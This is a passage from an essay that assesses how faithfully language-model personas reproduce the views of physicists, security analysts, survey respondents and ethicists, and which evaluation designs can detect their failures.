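The main analysis in *Can Machines Philosophize?* doesn't include GPT-3.5 Turbo's default answers to the 30 statements. If those were also about 8.4 points from the physicists' averages, the label "physicist" would not have brought the model's answers any closer to physicists' views. The analysis also doesn't compare each set of personas with a profession other than its own. If the physicist personas matched philosophers just as well, they would reflect what academics in general think about science rather than what physicists in particular think.

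The published averages are enough for a rough version of the second comparison. Henne and colleagues combined each person's ratings of the 22 statements into a realism score, from 0 for a strict instrumentalist to 100 for a strict realist. The personas' scores below come from subtracting the gaps that Pizzochero and Dellaferrera report.

| Realism score | Real people | Personas |
|---|---|---|
| Physicists | 68.9 | 61.2 |
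| Philosophers of science | 64.5 | 58.9 |

The personas ranked physicists and philosophers in the same order as the real groups, but the difference between them shrank from 4.3 points to 2.3. (The rounded human scores in the table differ by 4.4.) On overall score, the physicist personas were 7.7 points from real physicists and only 3.3 from real philosophers. The philosopher personas were further from real philosophers, at 5.6 points. These mismatches arose because both sets of personas were less realist than the people they represented. A statement-by-statement comparison might still show the physicist personas to be closer to real physicists.

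There is also little evidence that the finer details in the prompts helped. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera found that the personas did about equally well for theoretical and experimental physicists, for basic and applied researchers, and for most fields. But Henne and colleagues had found no difference in realism between these groups, so a model that ignored the details would also have matched each group about equally well. Only experience mattered, with senior physicists somewhat more realist (a correlation of 0.26), yet physicists with more than ten years' experience were among those the personas matched worst.

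Philosopher personas with the same position gave different answers, and Pizzochero and Dellaferrera infer from this that the model responded to more than the label. However, their sample prompt for a philosopher contains no other information about the person, so random variation between runs is a simpler explanation.

### Six security analysts

The results were much worse in computer security. Giarimpampa, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Using and Evaluating LLMs as Surrogate Experts*, studied security operations centres, the teams that watch an organisation's systems for attacks. Two managers, two analysts and two specialists answered a questionnaire about how their centres used AI. Six models, including GPT-4o and Gemini Flash, then received background details about the six people and answered on behalf of each. Every model did this ten times, producing 60 simulated responses.

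For questions that allowed one answer, the researchers counted exact matches. For questions that allowed several, they divided the number of options that both the person and the persona chose by the number that at least one of them chose. If an analyst ticked A, B and C and the persona ticked B, C and D, the similarity would be 2/4, or 0.5.

Similarity between models and experts was low and "in most cases zero". Different models also rarely agreed with each other. Repeated runs of one model overlapped only partly, but they were more similar to each other than to the experts. The zeros are hard to interpret because Giarimpampa and colleagues give their scale as −1 to 1 in one place and 0 to 1 in another. But when they shuffled the answers at random, the similarity between different models was also zero for two of the three question types, so most of the matches with experts were probably no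 better than chance.

The real experts' answers varied and sometimes conflicted, which the researchers attribute to differences in experience and workplace. The models gave moderate answers that resembled general best-practice advice, even when the personas differed in job and sector.

Six security analysts recruited through professional contacts can't show how opinion divides across their profession, since each accounts for 17% of the sample. They also disagreed widely with each other, so one analyst might have been as bad as the personas at predicting another's answers. Many of the questions were about the respondent's own workplace, such as how far it had automated its work, and a persona prompt that mentions a hospital doesn't specify what software the hospital has bought. The physicists rated general ideas that people have discussed in print for decades, which probably made their averages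 easier to predict.

Giarimpampa and colleagues also tried to reproduce an earlier study of 20 practitioners' views on security alarms. This time, each model estimated how the whole group had answered. Repeated runs gave almost identical estimates. These were close to the real percentages by one measure, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, but most models showed large mismatches by another, the chi-square divergence. The chi-square divergence divides each squared error by the real percentage, so it rises sharply when a model overestimates a rare answer.

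The two measures can give very different scores. Suppose 5%, 50% and 45% of the practitioners choose the three options in a question, and a model estimates 20%, 40% and 40%. On scales where 1 is a perfect match, the Jensen–Shannon score is 0.96 and the chi-square score is 0.68. The chi-square score is lower mainly because the model's estimate for the first option is four times the real share. But with only 20 practitioners, 5% is one person. If one more person had chosen the first option instead of the third, the chi-square score would have been 0.89. The mismatches that the researchers found may therefore be partly due to the small sample.

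### Professions that change their minds

The last security test used larger surveys of practitioners, which the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, published every year from 2017 to 2025 except 2020. Seven models estimated the results for each year, with ten runs per year. None came close to the real percentages in any year. The estimates were no closer for years before a model's training data ended than for later years, so the models did not seem to have memorised the older surveys.

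The models' estimates also stayed much the same from year to year, while the practitioners' answers changed. Giarimpampa and colleagues conclude that the models reproduce a fixed picture of the profession. This is less certain because the prompt template they printed doesn't mention a year, although they say they asked for answers reflecting practice in a given year. The year may have appeared in the background details, which the template abbreviates. If the prompts didn't clearly indicate the year, there was little to make the models' answers change.

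Any disciplinary persona could still plausibly hold outdated views. Pizzochero and Dellaferrera note that models mostly reflect the past views in their training text, and suggest supplying recent documents as a partial remedy. Moral opinions within a profession can change too, as philosophers' views on the trolley problem did between 2009 and 2020. A persona trained mainly on older writing could miss such a shift, and comparing the persona with a single survey would not show whether it was out of date.

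### Whether richer descriptions help

If a short label produces a moderate, generic expert, a fuller description might produce a more realistic one. The best tests of this idea are on the general public, not experts. They also include a prompt with no persona for comparison, which the physicist study lacks.

*Assessing the Reliability of Persona-Conditioned LLMs as Synthetic Survey Respondents* (Taday Morocho, Cima and colleagues, 2026) tested personas using 31 questions from the World Values Survey and the records of more than 2,300 Americans. Each persona described a person by up to eight characteristics, including age, education, religion and income. Adding a persona barely changed how often the models matched people's exact answers. Llama-2-13B matched 37.0% without a persona and 36.6% with one, while Qwen3-4B matched 39.1% without and 39.8% with. Random guessing would have matched 27.3%.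 Both models are small, and Llama 2 is old.

In *When Can Digital Personas Reliably Approximate Human Survey Findings?*, Jia, Sharma and colleagues (2026) obtained better results with newer models and much richer descriptions. They used a Dutch panel that surveys the same people repeatedly, so they could build personas from answers given before 2023 and test them against later answers. The table shows GPT-5.4's results for 500 people on the panel's regular questionnaires. The distance measures how far the simulated percentages for each question are from the real ones, and 0 means they are identical.

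| Information in the prompt | Distance from real percentages | Exact matches with the person |
|---|---|---|
| No persona | 0.530 | 47.8% |
| 34 background facts | 0.375 | 50.7% |
| Background and a summary of past answers | 0.338 | 52.1% |
| The same, plus the most relevant past answers | 0.306 | 53.1% |

The richest description reduced the distance by 42% but raised exact matches by only about five percentage points. So richer personas reproduced the range of opinion in a population much better than they predicted individual answers. They also failed to recover which people resembled one another. When Jia and colleagues separately grouped the real people and the personas by similar answers, the two sets of groups had almost nothing in common for nearly every model and type of description.

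*Item-Mean Surrogates* (Ahn, Mao and Lee, 2026) explains how a model can score well while capturing little about any individual. The paper splits each answer into the average answer to that question and the person's deviation from it. If the average is 60 and someone answers 80, the deviation is +20. A model that predicts 60 for everybody will have a fairly low error, but it will miss every deviation. In all four datasets examined, predicting the average of other people's answers was more accurate than using the model, by 1.1 to 2.9 points out of 100. One dataset contained the GPT-3 predictions from Argyle and colleagues' original study. The comparison is a little unfair, since the average comes from human answers that the models didn't have, but it still shows that high accuracy doesn't prove a persona reflects the individual it simulates.

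Ahn and colleagues then measured how much of the variation in people's deviations the models could predict. In one dataset, GPT-4.1 explained 0.10% with an empty persona, 2.19% with demographic details, and 4.44% with extensive records of earlier surveys and psychological tests. People's inconsistency is not the main reason these figures are low, because 61.2% of the variation persisted when people in a related dataset answered the same questions twice, about four weeks apart. The records also contained more information than GPT-4.1 used. A simple statistical model explained 9.00% of the variation from the same records, although it could also learn from other people's answers to each question.

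The kind of information in a persona seems to matter more than the amount. *Data-Driven Personas for Survey Simulation* (2026) reports that personas improved as they included more of a group's answers to questions in the same domain, but that personas built from behaviour in other domains rarely did better than a prompt with a single characteristic. For a sociologist asked about kidney sales, a list of publications on urban migration may therefore add very little, while earlier answers about other contested markets could help a lot. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026) cites studies in which personas built from years of a person's public comments did better than others. Many academics have a similar public record, but these studies don't test whether using it would make a disciplinary persona more faithful.

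To represent sociology, a panel needs the right mixture of positions, but it doesn't necessarily need to predict individuals' views. The Dutch panel results are more encouraging on the mixture, though they came from simulating 500 different people with detailed histories, not from a single sociologist persona. It may be easier to ask a model directly what share of sociologists would oppose kidney sales, then assign the personas' positions in that proportion. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* cites evidence that models describe the distribution of opinion in a group better than they simulate it. Still, the security models' poor estimates are a reason to check the share against a real survey before using it.

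### From electrons to ethics

Most of these results make sense if models have learned the typical answer to a question better than the reasons people depart from it. The physicist personas came close to the average but varied too little, as did the economist personas in their forecasts. Shi and Haupt's simulated philosophers were also too uniform. The security models did worse, perhaps because text about what practitioners should do is easier to find than text about what they do. If so, personas would do badly both on questions that a profession has seldom written about and on contested ones, where the simulated philosophers and economists were weakest.

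Neither the physicists nor the security analysts answered any moral questions. The closest question was whether to build a particle collider bigger than the Large Hadron Collider, which concerns what people should do. Real physicists gave the idea an average rating of 55.1, and those who were more realist about science were slightly more in favour (a correlation of 0.17). It would be interesting to test whether simulated physicists show the same weak link between a view about science and a practical judgement, or exaggerate it as the simulated philosophers exaggerated several links.

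The Dutch results suggest opposite predictions about how well personas would do on moral questions. Politics and values were among the subjects on which the personas came closest to the real percentages, perhaps because such views are fairly stable and can be inferred from people's earlier answers. But the personas matched individuals worst on questions that divided people, and designers tend to choose divisive moral questions for a panel.

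## Asking experts to judge the arguments

A persona could oppose kidney sales exactly as often as sociologists do and still give reasons that no sociologist would accept. Comparing survey answers would not reveal this, because the answers record only positions. To check the reasons, researchers have to show the arguments to experts in the field or ask them in advance what a good argument would contain.

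### Picking out the real Dennett

In blind identification, judges read unlabelled texts and try to tell which one a particular person or kind of person wrote. Schwitzgebel and colleagues (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, used this method to test a model of Daniel Dennett, an American philosopher of mind. They trained GPT-3 further on Dennett's works, then put ten philosophical questions to both Dennett and the model. They collected four of the model's answers to each question, without picking the best ones. Judges saw these four alongside Dennett's answer and chose the one they thought was his.

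Twenty-five experts on Dennett's work picked out his answers from a machine's 51% of the time. Guessing would have given 20%, and the researchers had predicted 80%. On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the machine's answers more often than Dennett's own. Readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while ordinary participants were close to chance.

One way to interpret the 51% is to assume that an expert either recognised Dennett's answer or guessed among all five. If k is the share of answers the experts recognised, then k + 0.2 × (1 − k) = 0.51, and k is about 39%. On this simple model, the experts guessed most of the time, even though they knew Dennett's work well and GPT-3 was a weak model by today's standards.

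If the experts had done no better than chance, it would have shown that the model could write a short answer that passes for Dennett's, but not that Dennett believed what the answer said. Dennett said he would have endorsed a few of the model's best answers, but that others got his views plainly wrong. The experiment was also easier for the model than a Turing test, in which the judge can ask follow-up questions. A persona may write one good paragraph about free will and then fail to defend it when questioned.

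Blind identification can favour caricature. Judges trying to pick out Dennett's writing will look for his favourite ideas and turns of phrase, so a text that exaggerates them may seem more like Dennett than a less typical paragraph he wrote himself. An odd phrase can also lead them to reject a machine answer whose philosophy is sound.

The method is harder to apply to a whole discipline. Dennett could say which answers were his and which views he held, but nobody can speak for all of sociology in that way. A researcher could mix a persona's arguments with arguments by working sociologists and ask other sociologists to identify the human ones. The result would depend on which sociologists wrote the human arguments and how much effort they put into them.

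### A newspaper ethicist and a chatbot

The philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' moral questions in The Ethicist, a New York Times column. In a 2025 study, Danica Dillion and colleagues compared his advice with GPT-4o's. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds*, 900 people rated advice on 50 dilemmas. Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist* reports that the raters found the model's advice more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's. Ratings for nuance did not differ significantly, and raters could often tell which advice came from the AI.

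These ratings measure how expert the advice seems to readers, not whether it agrees with experts. GPT-4o could have received higher ratings than Appiah even if it had recommended the opposite in every case. In Scientific American's report, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus objected that a rater who reads quickly might reject an answer Appiah had thought about for a long time. This is a strong objection to using the ratings to measure correctness, but a weaker one to using them to measure whether readers find the advice helpful.

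In a smaller study, *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice*, Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2026) asked experts to make a similar comparison. They used 20 dilemmas that the column had published after GPT-4's release, so the model could not have been trained on Appiah's replies. They note that GPT-4o's training data may have included some of the columns in the larger study. Seventeen academics and clergy responded. Six rated single pieces of advice for usefulness, and the other 11 saw both pieces side by side and chose the more useful one. None knew which advice came from the model and which from Appiah.

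The 11 experts chose GPT-4's advice in 61 of 110 comparisons (55.5%). This is not significantly different from an even split, but it is not good evidence of a tie either, because the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 34% to 75% when converted from odds to percentages. The experts might have had a clear preference for either source. Laypeople chose GPT-4's advice 59.6% of the time, with enough comparisons to make the difference from an even split statistically significant.

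This experiment comes close to testing a disciplinary persona. *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?* (Terwiesch and Meincke, 2023) prints the full prompt, which began "You are an ethicist answering reader questions" and included instructions about length and one of Appiah's replies as a model of style. But the researchers didn't test GPT-4 without the persona, so we don't know whether the word "ethicist" improved the advice.

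A usefulness rating can hide problems in the advice, as GPT-4's reply to one of the letters shows. A man with a trust fund that paid him $25,000 a month had told his spouse when they met that he worked as a consultant, and he asked whether to reveal the truth. GPT-4 encouraged him to do so and wrote at length about withholding information, but it never mentioned that he had lied about having a job. It also suggested that the spouse, a doctor, might have worked less hard if they had known about a safety net, although he had written that he repeatedly told the spouse there was no need to work. An expert could notice both problems and still rate the advice 5 out of 7.

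### Style and the source of an argument

Raters may also respond to how an argument sounds. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) had 299 American adults rate moral evaluations without knowing whether GPT-4 or a person had written them. The raters preferred GPT-4's. But undergraduates wrote the human evaluations, and *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a published reply, attributes the preference to style. Terwiesch and Meincke reduced this problem by matching the format of GPT-4's replies to Appiah's, and the replies averaged 323 and 343 words respectively.

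Knowing who wrote a text also affects how people judge it. In a second experiment by Meincke and colleagues, with 642 laypeople, 53.2% of participants preferred Appiah's advice when labels showed who had written each piece, compared with 46.3% without labels. Sociologists might judge an argument even more harshly if they know a chatbot wrote it in their name, so a fair test has to hide the source.

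Whether judges can spot the machine is a separate question from whether they accept its argument, and *A moral Turing test* treats the two separately. A sociologist might recognise a persona by its tidy paragraphs and still agree with its whole argument, or might mistake its argument for a colleague's and think it poor.

### Comparing a model's text with an expert's

Researchers can compare a model's answer with one an expert has already written, which removes the need to recruit judges. In *Are LLMs Complicated Ethical Dilemma Analyzers?*, Du, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected 196 dilemmas with expert opinions, mostly about research and engineering. Their experiment used only 51 of them, on subjects such as authorship, animal use and informed consent.

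Four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, answered each dilemma under five headings, from an introduction to key takeaways. The researchers also had models sort each expert's opinion into the same headings and told them to keep every section "very short". They then combined four measures of similarity into one score. Three measured shared words, phrases or characters, and together made up 46% of the weight. The fourth used embeddings to compare meaning.

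The models' average scores ranged from 0.41 to 0.45. All four did worst on proposed resolutions, at 0.25 to 0.30, where an expert's practical experience might matter most. The scores have no clear meaning without knowing how similar two experts' answers to the same dilemma would be, and each dilemma came with only one opinion. Du and colleagues describe the scores as accuracy, but a score of 0.45 doesn't mean that 45% of the reasoning was right. Four non-experts also answered the dilemmas. They scored well below the models on shared wording but much closer on meaning, which suggests that part of the models' lead came from phrasing.

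Scores based on shared words can hide a reversed verdict, as Nudo and colleagues noted. They can also miss the same reasoning when it is worded differently. In one of the dilemmas, a graduate student makes the final breakthrough in a project and a senior colleague claims the credit. The sentences below are invented.

| Sentence | Words shared with the expert's sentence | Same reasoning? |
|---|---|---|
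| Expert: "The student deserves credit because the last step was her idea." | 11 of 11 | – |
| Model A: "The student deserves no credit because the last step was his idea." | 10 of 11 | No |
| Model B: "Recognition belongs to whoever devised the decisive experiment, and she did." | 1 of 11 | Yes |

Embeddings would probably relate model B's sentence to the expert's, but they might still place model A's very close to it.

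Condensing the opinions also loses important detail. The expert on this case recommended that experienced scientists review the dispute, and suggested questions for them to ask, such as who had planned the experiments and how original the last step was. The expert also doubted that many universities would set up such a process or that many students would use it. The sample summary reduces the resolution to one sentence about an independent review or ethics committee. A model that suggested a committee would match this summary well, even if its answer included none of the expert's questions or doubts.

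### Listing what a good argument should contain

Argument coverage avoids the problem of wording. Experts list the points a good answer should include or avoid, and a grader checks the answer against each one. *MoReBench* (Chiu et al., 2025) recruited 53 specialists in moral philosophy, who wrote 23,018 criteria for 1,000 dilemmas. They weighted each criterion from −3 for a critical fault to +3 for a critical merit, and a second expert reviewed every list. A model graded the answers.

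Sociologists could write a similar list for the kidney question. This example is invented and much shorter than a real list, which has 20 or more criteria.

| Criterion | Weight | Persona's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Asks who would sell, and in what circumstances | +3 | Does this |
| Considers the sellers' standing afterwards | +2 | Doesn't do this |
| Considers whether unpaid donations would fall | +2 | Does this |
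| Claims that sociology has settled the moral question | −3 | Does this |

The persona meets the first and third criteria, so it scores 5 out of 10 points, or 50%. Unlike a usefulness rating, the list shows which criteria it lost the other points on.

A good list should not favour one verdict. To test this, the researchers had two groups of experts write arguments of about 500 words for opposite conclusions on 30 dilemmas. The two groups' arguments scored 0.53 and 0.55 on average, a difference that could easily be chance. These scores are also a useful standard for models, because they show that even good expert arguments fall well short of the maximum of 1.

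For 150 further dilemmas, experts listed what someone should say when reasoning only from one named moral theory, which is nearly a test of personas. The models averaged 65.9% on Kantian deontology and 64.8% on utilitarianism, but 58.0% on Aristotelian virtue ethics, where individual models ranged from 27.9% to 74.7%. A virtue ethicist persona on a panel may therefore represent the theory well or very poorly, depending on the model.

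A model that omits a point from its answer may still be able to produce it. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, had models write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas instead of answering them. The checklists of three leading models captured 83.6% to 89.0% of the content of the philosophers' lists, compared with 68.2% to 71.9% for the same models' ordinary answers. A panel could be useful if its agents raise points that a single answer would leave out. But asking one model for a checklist may do the same with less computation, and the two would be easy to compare.

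The checklist results may be too generous. Llama 3.2 3B, a small model, scored 81.2%, only a few points below the best models, although its ordinary answers scored 54.4%. Perhaps small models have learned nearly as much about moral considerations as large ones. Or a long list of general points, such as "considers the effects on everyone involved", may earn credit for many specific ones.

Zhu and Lazar also judged that 44% of the philosophers' criteria broke MoReBench's own requirement that criteria be general, and rewriting them raised the models' scores by 18.4 points on average. The models' checklists contained more than twice as many unmatched points as the philosophers' did. The philosophers may have overlooked some of those points, but the count doesn't show that a philosopher would think them worth raising.

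*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) compared models with professional philosophers and the general public, first on standard moral scenarios and then on new ones that mixed the morally relevant facts with irrelevant details. Models did well on the standard scenarios, but several did worse than people on the new ones. Most panels debate short dilemmas such as Heinz's, in which nearly every detail matters, so their personas seldom have to pick out the relevant facts as an expert would.

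### Checks by designers and students

A panel's designers can also check its personas themselves. Seo and colleagues, whose discussion system pairs moral theories with fields of study, agreed on three general ideas that each persona should raise at every stage of a discussion. They then ran simulated discussions in which the agents had to take part in every round, and looked for the expected ideas. In pilot sessions, they asked participants whether each persona seemed distinctive and representative of its perspective, and they began the main study only after the participants said yes.

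This is a small version of argument coverage, and many personas are checked less thoroughly. It can reveal when a care ethicist persona fails to mention vulnerable people. But the same researchers wrote both the persona and the list, so if they misunderstood care ethics, the persona would pass by repeating their mistake. The team specialises in human–computer interaction and has taught ethics to computing students, which is different from working in care ethics or social welfare.

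Students can tell whether three personas sound different from one another, but to judge whether a persona represents social welfare, they would need to know what people in that field argue about. Otherwise they can only compare the persona with their own idea of the field, which a caricature would match very well. A social worker might object that the persona always argues for including everyone and never addresses who will do the work or which client has to wait.

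The check was reasonable for a classroom tool. Seo and colleagues presented the personas as fellow undergraduates so that students would challenge them rather than defer to them. Using the same personas to represent professional opinion would require a different check.

### What each design would catch

| Design | Factual errors | Missing arguments | False unanimity | Arguments no practitioner would make |
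|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind identification of single answers | Only if they give the machine away | Rarely | No | Often |
| Expert ratings | Only if they lower the score | Rarely | No | Sometimes |
| Similarity to one expert's text | Rarely | Partly | No | Rarely |
| Coverage of an expert list | Only if the list mentions them | Yes | Only if the list requires disagreement | Only if the list mentions them |
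| Designers' own list | Rarely | Only the expected ones | No | Rarely |
| Corrections by several practitioners | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes |

A list of criteria written by experts would probably not mention CogniAlign's mistake about kin selection, because few people would think to warn a biologist against treating a wife as a genetic relative. Fewer than one in ten of MoReBench's criteria describe something to avoid. A rater might notice the mistake but take off a point without saying why. An evolutionary biologist asked to correct the argument would cross the sentence out, which is the main advantage of asking practitioners for corrections instead of scores.

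False unanimity, where personas make experts seem to agree more than they do, is the hardest failure to catch because it shows up only across several answers. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* describes an early version of the problem in MedEthEx, a program that learned from a medical ethicist's judgements. MedEthEx needed one definitive answer to each training case, so it could not learn from two ethicists who disagreed. Comparing a persona with a single expert also leaves out disagreement between experts. That doesn't matter for a model meant to imitate only Dennett, but an ethicist persona that matched Appiah perfectly would still be a poor guide to what ethicists in general think.

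One remedy is to have judges compare sets of answers. In the earlier toy example, 60 of 100 sociologists thought selling kidneys was wrong, while the persona gave that answer in 97% of runs. The chance that ten runs of the persona would all give that answer is about 74% (0.97¹⁰), while the chance that ten randomly chosen sociologists would all agree is less than 1%. A judge who saw ten answers from each source could often identify the persona from its uniformity, even if each answer could pass as a sociologist's on its own.

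Practitioners could also say whether a competent colleague might make each argument and, separately, whether they would make it themselves. If 90% of sociologists said yes to the first question and 30% to the second, the argument would be a legitimate minority view. It would then be wrong to delete it as a mistake, or for an arbiter to report it as the view of sociology.
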